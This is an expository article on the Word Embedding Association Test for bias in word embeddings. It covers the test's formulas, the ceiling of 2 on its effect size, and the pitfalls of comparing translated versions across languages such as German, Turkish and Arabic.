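# Translated and contextual versions of the Word Embedding Association Test

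## How the original association test works

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test of how strongly a language model links two groups of words, such as flower names and insect names, to two other groups, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. It works on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that such models use to represent words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the test and was published in the journal *Science* in 2017. A 2025 thesis, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, still describes WEAT as "arguably the most popular benchmark" for bias in word embeddings.

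The three researchers built the test for English and for models that give every word one fixed vector. Others have since adapted it to more than twenty languages and to contextual models, in which a word's vector depends on the surrounding text. They often compare the resulting scores as if they were all on the same scale. Whether that comparison is fair depends heavily on how the scores are calculated.

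### A reaction-time test in people

WEAT copies the design of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological test that infers associations from how fast people sort words. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, set it up in five steps. A person at a keyboard first sorts flower names to the left key and insect names to the right. Next come pleasant words (left) and unpleasant words (right). In the third step the two tasks alternate on the same two keys, so that flowers share a key with pleasant words. The fourth step swaps the sides for flowers and insects, and the fifth combines the tasks again, this time with insects and pleasant words on one key. Someone who associates flowers with pleasantness will find the third step easier than the fifth, and the difference in reaction time is the measure. (Half the participants met the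 two combinations in the opposite order.)

In the first experiment, 32 psychology students were on average 167 milliseconds slower when insects, rather than flowers, shared a key with pleasant words, and 186 milliseconds slower when weapons, rather than musical instruments, did. Greenwald and colleagues reported these as effect sizes of 1.35 and 1.66, calculated by dividing the mean difference in log reaction time by its standard deviation across the students. The scores correlated only weakly with the students' answers to questionnaires about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons (r of about 0.19 on average), though nearly everybody likes flowers, which leaves little variation to correlate.

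### From reaction times to vectors

A word embedding places each word at a point in a space of, typically, 300 dimensions. An algorithm works out the coordinates from a large body of text, in such a way that words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. Caliskan and colleagues did not train their own. They downloaded vectors made with GloVe, a widely used embedding algorithm, from 840 billion words of web text, and let the closeness of two vectors stand in for a fast reaction. Their measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

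$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their length. It can mislead, particularly in newer models, but for fixed word vectors the choice of measure seems to matter little. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) reran the English tests with straight-line distance and got nearly identical results.

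### The calculation

WEAT needs four word lists. Two of them, X and Y, hold the target words, the things under comparison (flowers and insects). The other two, A and B, hold the attribute words, which the targets may lean towards (pleasant and unpleasant words). Each target word *w* first gets an association score, its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

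$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a})-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

The test statistic adds up the scores of one target list and subtracts those of the other:

$$S(X,Y)=\sum_{x\in X}s_x-\sum_{y\in Y}s_y,\qquad\text{where } s_w \text{ is short for } s(w,A,B)$$

The effect size *d* takes the difference between the two lists' mean scores and divides it by the standard deviation of the scores of all target words together:

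$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s_x-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s_y}{\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s_w}$$

Last comes a permutation test. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and gives as the p-value the share of splits whose test statistic exceeds the real one:

$$p=\Pr_i\left[S(X_i,Y_i)>S(X,Y)\right]$$

(The prose of the original article speaks of permuting attribute words. Its formula reshuffles target words, and later work follows the formula.)

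A positive *d* means that X leans towards A more than Y does. Researchers normally order the lists so that a positive value is stereotype-congruent, meaning it matches the direction psychologists found in people, and a negative value is a reversed effect. The sign therefore depends on the order of the lists. For instance, Lauscher and Glavaš reverse the original order of the old and young names in Test 10 but don't swap pleasant and unpleasant, so following their table exactly would flip the sign.

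Suppose there are two flowers, with association scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and two insects, with scores of −0.10 and 0.00. The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.30. The four scores have a mean of 0.10 and deviate from it by 0.20, 0.10, −0.20 and −0.10, so the squared deviations add to 0.10. Dividing that by four gives the population variance, 0.025, and a standard deviation of 0.158, so *d* is 0.30/0.158, or about 1.90. Dividing by three instead gives the sample variance, about 0.033, and a standard deviation of 0.183, so *d* is about 1.64.

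Both the sample and the population standard deviation are in use. The original article has only "std-dev"; *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version, while *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the population one. The choice changes *d* by about 1% with fifty target words and 3% with sixteen, so it matters only in a toy example like this one.

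The p-value of the example is close to worthless because four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways. The test statistics for these splits are 0.60 (the real one), 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.60. No split exceeds the real one, so the formula returns p = 0. If the real split is counted as well, as many statisticians would do, p is 1/6, the lowest value possible with four words. Eight words per list allow 12,870 splits, and 25 per list allow more than a hundred trillion, so the p-value is informative for lists of those sizes. It indicates whether the difference between the lists is larger than a random regrouping of the same words would give. It does not measure variation between people because, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, the "subjects" of the test are words.

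### Why d cannot exceed 2

The divisor of *d* is the spread of all target words, and that spread already includes the gap between the two groups. Call the difference between the group means *D* and the average variance inside the groups σ². For two lists of equal size, the population variance of all the scores is σ² + D²/4, so that

$$d=\frac{D}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+D^2/4}}$$

Moving the groups further apart increases both the numerator and the denominator. Even when all flowers share one score and all insects share another, so that σ is zero, *d* is only 2. Schröder and colleagues prove that this is the maximum. The maximum is slightly lower when the denominator uses the sample standard deviation.

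This makes *d* a different quantity from the ordinary Cohen's *d* for two groups, which divides by the spread within the groups alone and has no ceiling. In the 1998 IAT study, Greenwald and colleagues computed the ordinary kind when they compared Korean American with Japanese American students, and got values as high as 2.65. In the worked example the spread within each pair is 0.05, so an ordinary *d* would be 6.0 where WEAT gives 1.90. The conversion, with population standard deviations throughout, is

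$$d_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{1-d^2/4}}$$

The WEAT effect size is often confused with Cohen's *d*. *Calculation of WEAT effect size*, a manual page for the software package sweater, says the result can be interpreted like Cohen's *d*. *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality* (España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, 2022) calls it Cohen's *d* and grades it on a scale made for that measure, from "very small" to "huge". This does no harm for small effects, since an ordinary *d* of 0.8 corresponds to a WEAT effect size of 0.74. But the WEAT scale is badly compressed near the top, where an increase from 1.8 to 1.9 corresponds to an increase from 4.1 to 6.1 in ordinary *d*. Many published WEAT results are in this upper range.

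Because *d* divides the difference between the two lists by their spread, it can also be large when the difference is tiny. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows this with one word per target list, where *d* is +2 or −2 whatever the words are. With "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes, "door" comes out as more male than "curtain" at *d* = 2, but with "woman" and "man" it comes out as more female, also at *d* = 2. For "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly", the underlying difference was only 0.001, and *d* was still 2. Nobody runs WEAT on single words in practice, so this is a warning about short lists and not a refutation of the test. But several of the ten standard tests have only six or eight words per list.

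Schröder and colleagues also found the effect in realistic conditions. They scored two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model, and the selection in which male and female jobs were more clearly separated got the lower *d*. They also show that *d* can be zero when single words have strong associations. For example, if one flower and one insect score 0.30 and another flower and another insect score −0.30, both groups average zero. If all target words have the same score, the divisor is zero and *d* is undefined. They conclude that WEAT can confirm an association but cannot rule one out, and that large differences in *d* between models are meaningful while small ones may not be. Unlike the limits of the raw association scores, the limits of *d* are ±2 for every model and every pair of attribute lists. This makes *d* modestly comparable across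 models, but a value of 1.2 in one model need not mean the same as 1.2 in another.

Another criticism is that the test reduces each target word to a single number, its mean similarity to all the attribute words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, point out that a word moderately close to every pleasant word can get the same score as a word very close to three of them and far from the rest. The significance test uses only the averages, so it ignores this variation and the result looks more certain than the individual cosines justify.

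### The ten tests and the 2017 results

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on ten combinations of word lists, which later papers cite by number. The table gives the number of words in each target list and each attribute list, the effect size in people where there was a matching IAT, and the results with GloVe. The last column gives the results of their rerun with word2vec, another embedding algorithm, on about 100 billion words of Google News.

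| Test | Target words | Attribute words | Words per list (target / attribute) | d in people | d, GloVe | p, GloVe | d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 / 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| 2 | Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 / 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
| 3 | European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 / 25 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
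| 4 | The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 / 25 | none | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
| 5 | As Test 4 | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 / 8 | none | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| 6 | Male, female names | Career, family | 8 / 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| 7 | Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 / 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| 8 | Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 / 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
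| 9 | Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 / 7 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.30 |
| 10 | Young people's, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 / 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

With GloVe, all ten effects were stereotype-congruent and statistically significant. The names in Tests 4 and 5 come from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 identical résumés and found that those with European American names drew 50% more interview offers. Caliskan and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the table's figures for people and GloVe to conclude that the vectors are more stereotyped than people on Test 6 and less so on Test 8. The human figures describe variation between people or trials, while the word-vector figures describe variation between words and cannot exceed 2.

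In the last column, nine of the ten effects remain after the change of algorithm and text, but the racial effect in Test 3 drops from 1.41 to 0.58 and the age effect in Test 10 disappears. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller corpus, in which many of the names are rare. Corpus size cannot be the full explanation, because Lauscher and Glavaš later held the text constant and still found large differences between algorithms. On English Wikipedia, GloVe vectors gave 1.16, 1.36 and 1.40 for Tests 3 to 5. Vectors from fastText, a third algorithm, gave −0.09, −0.17 and −0.18 on the same tests, none of them significant. The Test 1 score, however, was higher with fastText (1.67) than with GloVe (1.41). A WEAT score therefore depends partly on the algorithm, even when the language and text are the same, and comparisons between languages have to take this into account.

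### Where the English words came from

According to España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, the pleasant and unpleasant words of Tests 1 and 2 come from ratings by college students in Ohio in the 1980s. The flowers, insects, instruments and weapons come largely from a 1969 study in which students in Maryland and Illinois had thirty seconds to write down as many members of a category as they could. Greenwald and colleagues picked words from this material that their own students would know and could not misclassify. Caliskan and colleagues then took the word lists from the IAT studies and deleted words that were too rare. In Test 3 they kept 32 of the 50 names in each group, removing African American names that hardly occurred in the corpus and an equal number of European American names at random.

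The test's words should be familiar and unambiguous, and both requirements matter more for vectors than for people. A rare word has a poor vector because the algorithm has seen few examples of it, and an ambiguous word has a vector that blends its meanings. A student who sees "fly" under the labels "flower" and "insect" knows it means the insect, but the vector for "fly" also reflects the word's use in sentences about aeroplanes. The same problem affects "cricket" among the insects and "club" and "tank" among the weapons. The English lists therefore do not fully meet their own standard, and translation can add more ambiguity, as when "blade" becomes Spanish *hoja*, which also means a sheet of paper.

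Ethayarajh and colleagues add a requirement, not mentioned in the original article, that the two attribute words be equally frequent. They prove, under idealised conditions, that otherwise a word equally associated with both in the text gets unequal cosines with them in GloVe and the common version of word2vec. This happens because a vector's length depends on how common its word is, and cosine divides by length. The problem is small for "man" and "woman", which occur about equally often in most corpora, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may differ more in frequency.

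### Models that the test was not built for

GloVe, word2vec and fastText produce static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Models such as BERT and GPT-2 produce contextual embeddings. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) notes that in these embeddings a word's vector changes with its context. For example, "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". WEAT's formulas still apply to contextual embeddings, but researchers must choose which of a word's many vectors to use.

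Researchers testing a contextual model must also choose which layer's vectors to use. The model starts from a fixed vector for each item in its vocabulary and passes it through a series of layers, each of which mixes in more information from the surrounding text and produces a new vector for the word. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes feeding each word to BERT alone, between the markers for the start and end of a text, then computing WEAT separately at each layer and averaging the results. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño instead report results for the fixed starting vectors and the next-to-last layer.

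These models also cut text into subword pieces to handle rare and unseen words. A common word may be one piece, while the name of a rare flower may be four, and the researcher must then combine the vectors for those pieces. fastText, though static, also builds its vectors partly from fragments of words. Splitting words most affects multilingual models, which are trained on text in many languages at once. Multilingual BERT covers 104 languages with a shared vocabulary of 110,000 pieces. The other way to bring languages together is to train a separate set of vectors for each and then map one set onto the other.

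### Association and bias

The formulas above measure association, which is the relative closeness of lists of vectors. "Bias" is a judgement about an association, and the literature uses the word loosely enough to cause confusion. Caliskan and colleagues use it in the technical sense of machine learning, where a bias is any prior information, which an intelligent system needs in order to act. They call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and reserve "prejudiced" for actions based on such a bias. In their terms, a preference for flowers over insects is morally neutral, while an association of African American names with unpleasant words is a problem. They also found that some associations are accurate. In a related test, the closeness of 50 occupation words to female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs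 in the United States.

WEAT uses the same calculation whether a word's association comes from its definition or from a stereotype. "Queen" is close to female words by definition and "nurse" by stereotype, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition of a biased word covers both. Anyone interpreting a WEAT score has to decide which kind of association it reflects, and the answer may differ between societies as well as between words.

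WEAT also doesn't measure how a system that uses the vectors behaves. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) classes it as an intrinsic measure, which is based on a model's vectors or probabilities. Extrinsic measures are based on behaviour on a task. For example, a *d* of 1.41 on Test 3 describes associations in a set of GloVe vectors. To learn whether a program that sorts résumés with those vectors would treat applicants unequally, one has to test the program on résumés.

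## Translating the English word lists

In 2019 Lauscher and Glavaš translated the WEAT lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish to create XWEAT. They wanted languages from several families for which they could find native speakers. Turkish is the only one of the six that is not Indo-European. Earlier work on languages other than English had covered only gender, in German, Dutch and Spanish.

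### Building XWEAT

A machine translation system produced the first version of each list. Native speakers who were also fluent in English then corrected the mistakes and put in better-fitting words where they knew any. Some English words have a male and a female form in the other language, such as German *Freund* and *Freundin* for "friend". In those cases the translators entered both, so that a masculine or feminine ending would not tilt a list towards one gender. (A side effect is that "friend" counts twice among the German pleasant words and once among the English ones.)

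Lauscher and Glavaš left the personal names in Tests 3 to 6 unchanged. Names like Jamel and Hakim are rare in most foreign vocabularies, and a word without a vector can't be used in the test. They dropped a test if 20% or less of the words in any of its lists had vectors. This removed Tests 3, 4, 5 and 10, which were all the tests on race and age. Test 6 stayed because its English first names, such as Paul and Lisa, appear in every language's Wikipedia.

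The 20% rule is lenient, since a list of eight words passes with only two present. The paper does not report how many words were missing from each list that passed. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño later counted the missing words for Tests 1 and 2, which have a hundred words each. In the Wikipedia vectors, Turkish lacked 11 words from Test 1 and 5 from Test 2.

### Six tests in seven languages

For the comparison, Lauscher and Glavaš used a separate set of fastText vectors for each language, trained on that language's Wikipedia. An asterisk marks an effect that is not significant at the 5% level.

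| Test | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flowers, insects) | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 2 (instruments, weapons) | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| 6 (names, career and family) | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| 7 (mathematics, arts) | 1.30 | 0.46* | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72* | 0.59* | −0.88 |
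| 8 (science, arts) | 1.30 | 0.05* | 1.16 | 0.10* | 0.13* | 0.37* | 1.72 |
| 9 (physical, mental disease) | 1.72 | 0.82* | 1.71 | 1.57 | −0.40* | 1.73 | 1.09* |

Tests 1, 2 and 6 come out stereotype-congruent and significant in all seven languages. Tests 7, 8 and 9 are all over the place.

The agreement on Test 6 is less impressive than it looks, because the names are English in every language. In a Turkish or Croatian encyclopedia, "John" and "Kate" are mostly British and American people, so the test measures how Turkish and Croatian editors write about foreigners. If the names also stayed in Latin letters in Russian, as "did not translate or modify" implies, they would occur there mainly in titles and quotations. One of the eight female names, Donna, is also the ordinary Italian word for "woman". Lauscher and Glavaš read Test 6 as showing the highest gender bias in Turkish and Russian and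 the lowest in German, but it is hard to see how these names could support that ranking.

The oddest result is in the Turkish column, where mathematics leans female (−0.88) but science leans male (1.72). Seven of the eight arts words are the same in both tests, so a social explanation would require Turkish writers to hold opposite stereotypes about two related school subjects. The word lists are a likelier cause. Three of the eight words in each English gender list are pronouns, and Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". A word that appears in both attribute lists cancels out, so only the nouns would affect the score. Turkish *kız* adds to the problem because it means both "girl" and "daughter".

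The paper has a few slips. The six Turkish scores average 0.97, but the printed average is 0.88, and the text ranks Italian near the top on Test 2 although Spanish and Russian score higher in the table. The missing asterisk on −0.88 is also puzzling. Under the paper's formula, the permutation test counts only regroupings that score higher than the real one, so a negative effect can never be significant. Presumably Lauscher and Glavaš tested negative effects in the other direction.

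### How much the scores vary within English

Lauscher and Glavaš also made two comparisons within English, which help show how large the differences between languages are. In the first, they kept the text (Wikipedia) and varied the algorithm, using GloVe, fastText, CBOW (the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours) and dict2vec (which also learns from dictionary definitions). In the second, they used only GloVe and compared vectors from Wikipedia, Common Crawl (general web text) and tweets. The table compares the resulting ranges with the range across languages.

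| Test | Seven languages, same algorithm | English, different algorithms | English, different corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 to 1.67 | 1.20 to 1.67 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.83 to 1.55 | 1.38 to 1.66 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| 3 | dropped | −0.28 to 1.16 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.59 to 1.87 | 1.75 to 1.83 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| 7 | −0.88 to 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.48 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.05 to 1.72 | 0.39 to 1.30 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
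| 9 | −0.40 to 1.73 | 1.35 to 1.72 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| 10 | dropped | −0.61 to 1.17 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

On Test 1, the range of scores across seven languages falls almost exactly within the range across algorithms in English alone. A score of 1.21, for example, could come from Turkish text or from running CBOW on English. On Test 3, the racial test, switching from GloVe to CBOW lowers the score from 1.16 to −0.28, a larger difference than any between languages on Tests 1, 2 or 6.

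Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText picks up less bias because it uses word fragments and so relies less on which words occur together. This can't be the main reason, since CBOW uses no fragments and scores even lower on the three racial tests. The tweet vectors scored lower than the Common Crawl vectors on every test, and their results on Tests 7 to 10 were not significant. This surprised Lauscher and Glavaš, who had expected user-written text to be more biased than an encyclopedia. The corpora differ in size as well as style, so the result doesn't show that people on Twitter were less prejudiced than Wikipedia's editors.

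Scores on tests 7 to 9, however, vary more across languages than across algorithms or corpora in English, so the choice of algorithm cannot fully explain the variation. The rest must come from the languages, the cultures or the translated lists.

### Is German text less biased?

Lauscher and Glavaš argue that a larger corpus contains more contexts in which a bias can show, so they expect low scores for Croatian and Turkish, which have the smallest Wikipedias of the seven languages. German also has low scores, but its Wikipedia is the second largest. They suggest a cultural explanation for this, that German texts "are indeed less biased than texts in other languages".

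The low German average (0.92, against 1.56 for English) comes mostly from Tests 7, 8 and 9. On the three tests that were significant in every language, German averages 1.40, slightly below Italian (1.45) and Croatian (1.46). So the evidence that German scores lower depends on three tests with six or eight words per target list, none of which gave a significant result in German.

A non-significant result on lists this short is weak evidence of anything. Under random regrouping of *N* target words in two equal lists, the effect size has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

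$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

when *d* uses the population standard deviation. For the 16 words of Tests 7 and 8 this is 0.52. A one-sided test at the 5% level then requires a *d* of roughly 0.85, and for the 12 words of Test 9 roughly 1.0. With the 50 words of Test 1, about 0.47 is enough. The German 0.46 on Test 7 would therefore be close to significant if the lists were as long as those of Test 1. As things stand, it is compatible with no association and also with a fairly strong one. Lauscher and Glavaš compare each score with zero and never test whether the German score differs from the English one, which is what their inference needs.

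The longer lists of Tests 1 and 2 allow a better check. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño reran the XWEAT versions of both tests on several sets of vectors, and resampled the words in the lists 5,000 times to get a 95% interval for each effect size. The table shows results for three of these sets: fastText vectors from Wikipedia, fastText vectors from Common Crawl and Wikipedia together, and vectors they trained on equal amounts of web text, about 1.8 billion words per language.

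| Test and vectors | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, Wikipedia | 1.7 (1.3 to 1.8) | 1.3 (0.5 to 1.6) | 1.2 (0.4 to 1.6) |
| Test 1, Common Crawl and Wikipedia | 1.3 (0.7 to 1.6) | 1.3 (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.6 (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Test 1, equal amounts of text | 1.3 (0.7 to 1.6) | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.4) | 1.5 (1.1 to 1.7) |
| Test 2, Wikipedia | 1.6 (1.2 to 1.8) | 1.2 (0.5 to 1.6) | 1.0 (−0.1 to 1.5) |
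| Test 2, Common Crawl and Wikipedia | 1.6 (1.2 to 1.8) | 1.3 (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.3 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Test 2, equal amounts of text | 1.3 (0.8 to 1.6) | 1.5 (0.8 to 1.7) | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.4) |

The German and English intervals overlap in every row. German is level with English in one row and above it in another, where its 1.5 is the highest score of all nine languages in the study. Turkish, the lowest of the seven on Test 1 in the XWEAT table, becomes the highest of the nine once web text is included. The equal-sized corpora also count against the idea that corpus size drives the differences, because Turkish still scores 1.5 on Test 1 and Russian only 0.4. (The Wikipedia vectors come from a different fastText training method than the other two sets, so text is not the only thing that changes between the rows.)

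Cross-lingual results also suggest that the German gender words are at fault in Test 7. Lauscher and Glavaš mapped pairs of languages onto a common space to combine target words from one language with attribute words from another. German mathematics and arts words scored 1.51 with English gender words, but English mathematics and arts words scored only 0.34 with German gender words, which was not significant. If German writers didn't link mathematics with men, the first score should have been low too. The usual German word for "his", *sein*, is also the verb "to be", and *sie* means "she", "they" and, with a capital letter, "you", so the vectors for these words carry little information about gender. Grammatical gender may add to the confusion, since German nouns such as *Mathematik* are masculine, feminine or neuter.

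Real differences in bias between languages are still quite plausible. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, compared gender associations in word vectors with people's scores on the Implicit Association Test. Lupyan's summary, published by Carnegie Mellon University, is that languages with greater gender biases tend to have speakers with greater gender biases. The link is only a correlation, though it persisted under various controls, and Lewis noted that critics find the Implicit Association Test unreliable. Even so, a pattern across 25 languages is much better evidence of real differences than low scores for one language in a table of seven.

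### What translation does to a word list

Even a correct translation can turn a familiar, unambiguous word into a rare or ambiguous one, or give two words on a list the same translation. Besides the ambiguous Spanish *hoja* for "blade", España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño point to "fiddle" and "violin", which both become *violín*, so the list of instruments loses a word. In *Human Biases in Multilingual Models*, España-Bonet (2023) adds "gnat", whose translation, *jején*, she doubts is frequent enough. The English list of insects also includes both "cockroach" and "roach", which are both *cucaracha* in Spanish.

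A badly translated word does limited damage in a list of 25, but much more in Tests 6 to 9, where each word makes up at least an eighth of its list. The gender words in Tests 7 and 8 are especially hard to translate. Italian *suo* means both "his" and "hers", because it agrees with the thing owned rather than the owner. One published Italian version of Test 7 includes *suo* in both the male and female lists, so the two cancel out. Swedish has no general word for "uncle" or "grandfather", only separate words for the mother's and father's sides. The Swedish version of Test 8 takes the male relatives from the father's side and the female relatives from the mother's, so the lists differ by side of the family as well as gender.

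Native speakers checked XWEAT's translations for errors, but software packages can distribute lists that no native speaker has checked. The documentation for WEFE, a toolkit for measuring bias in word vectors, includes *Multilingual Gender Bias Measurement Examples*, which warns users that its word sets come from Google Translate and may contain mistranslations.

### Arabic

A year later, Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020) added Arabic in *AraWEAT*. They translated the lists with Google Translate and hired a native speaker of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, to check the results. They again included both gendered forms, such as the male and female words for "engineer". They dropped all the tests based on names, this time including Test 6, partly because names are hard to "translate" and partly because racial bias against African Americans is less relevant in Arabic-speaking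 countries. For the ready-made vectors, they also dropped Test 9 because fewer than 20% of its words were in the vocabulary, which left only Tests 1, 2, 7 and 8.

Translation can change a word list considerably even when a native speaker has checked the result. In the Arabic version of Test 7, which the paper prints in full, each gender list has seven words instead of the English version's eight, because *lahu* is used for both "him" and "his" and *lahā* for both "her" and "hers". The word for geometry, *handasa*, also means engineering. Written Arabic normally omits short vowels, so the word for poetry looks the same as the word for hair.

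Here are the effect sizes for six sets of vectors. AraVec is a collection of Arabic word2vec vectors, and skip-gram is the version of word2vec that predicts the words around a given word.

| Vectors | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 7 | Test 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, Modern Standard Arabic | 0.85 | 0.51* | −0.15* | 0.05* |
| fastText, Egyptian Arabic | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.65* | 0.09* |
| AraVec skip-gram, Wikipedia | 0.27* | 0.98 | 0.22* | 0.13* |
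| AraVec skip-gram, Twitter | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.38* | −0.98* |
| AraVec CBOW, Wikipedia | 0.43* | 1.21 | 0.57* | −0.38* |
| AraVec CBOW, Twitter | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.41* | −0.49* |

No gender effect is significant in any row. Lauscher and colleagues conclude that Egyptian Arabic text contains slightly more bias than Modern Standard Arabic. The Egyptian scores are higher on all four tests, but the evidence comes from only one pair of vector sets, and the gap on Test 1 (0.32) is smaller than the gap between Wikipedia and Twitter when both use skip-gram (0.94). Lauscher and colleagues used the same standard Arabic lists for both because they found that the dialects had different words in only a negligible fraction of cases.

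They also report that Twitter text is on average no more biased than Wikipedia, in line with the English result. The averages over the four tests are nearly equal, but the two sources differ greatly on Test 1, where Twitter shows a clear preference for flowers over insects and Wikipedia shows no significant preference. This is probably because the Wikipedia vectors for the translated flowers and insects are poor, not because Arabic Wikipedia is neutral about insects. Technical settings also affect the results. With skip-gram on Wikipedia alone, the Test 2 result ranged from 0.66 to 1.19, depending on the number of dimensions and on whether phrases had their own vectors.

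The WEAT scores in Lauscher and colleagues' paper do not support its claim that implicit gender bias in Arabic news rose steadily between 2007 and 2017. They trained separate CBOW vectors on news from individual years, using samples of 300,000 and of a million sentences. In the larger samples, Test 7 gave 0.08, 0.92, 0.32, 0.50, 0.97, 0.72 and 0.95 in chronological order. Only the three scores above 0.9 were significant, and none were significant in the smaller samples.

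A different measure, clustering accuracy, did rise. An algorithm sorts the target words into two clusters by their vectors, and the score is the share of words grouped with the rest of their own list, where 0.5 is chance. In the million-sentence samples, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.72. In the smaller samples, it started at 0.75, fell to 0.50 in 2010 and ended at 0.75. But the target words for Test 7 are mathematics words and arts words, and the clustering uses no male or female words. A rising score means that the vectors separate the two lists more cleanly. That could come from better vectors or from a change in what newspapers covered, and it doesn't show that Arabic news became more sexist.

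Training on all the years together gave 0.56 on Test 7, which was not significant, and −0.73 on Test 8. Mathematics thus leans towards men and science towards women, the reverse of the Turkish pattern, although the two tests again use nearly the same arts words. Tests 7 and 8 do not seem to measure one stable stereotype outside English.

### Replacing the names

XWEAT and its Arabic extension dropped the racial tests because American names don't carry the same racial associations in other countries. In 2021, two researchers in Switzerland instead looked for names that would serve the same purpose in Italy, Sweden and Switzerland. They used fastText vectors from Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and estimated each p-value from 100,000 random regroupings.

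The Swedish version of Test 5 compares 18 popular names from official statistics with 18 Afghan, Indian and Syrian names, chosen in proportion to those groups' shares of the population. The Italian version uses a website for choosing baby names, because no statistics on foreign names were found. Its "foreign" names include Kevin, Jennifer, William and Sharon, so the Italian test provides little evidence about immigrants. In both languages, the local names were significantly closer to pleasant words (p = 0.012 for Italian and 0.040 for Swedish).

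A further test on German vectors compared common Swiss names with names from Kosovo, North Macedonia and Turkey, and again found a significant difference (p = 0.002). The researchers also ran separate tests for men and women, replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words with words for professional success and failure, such as the German words for "salary" and "welfare". Both results were significant. These lists describe a prejudice in Switzerland that a translation of the American lists could not have described.

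However, the reported effect sizes aren't WEAT effect sizes and aren't comparable with those in the XWEAT table. The researchers give the same formula as Caliskan and colleagues, under which *d* cannot exceed 2, but report 3.08 for Test 6 in Italian and 3.74 in Swedish. The Swedish 3.74 is also not significant (p = 0.13), while the Swiss test of men's names and professional success has an effect size of 0.02 and a p-value of 0.0003. With eight names per list, a *d* of 0.02 should give a p-value close to 0.5. The reported values are also absolute, so a reversed effect would look like a stereotype-congruent one.

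By p-value, Test 6 was significant only in Italian, Test 8 only in Swedish, and Test 7 in both, though only just in Italian (p = 0.04995). One of the two researchers had earlier found neither Test 7 nor Test 8 significant in German or French. Her German results agree with the weak ones in XWEAT, but she had to alter the German wording, so a problem with the gender words could explain both.

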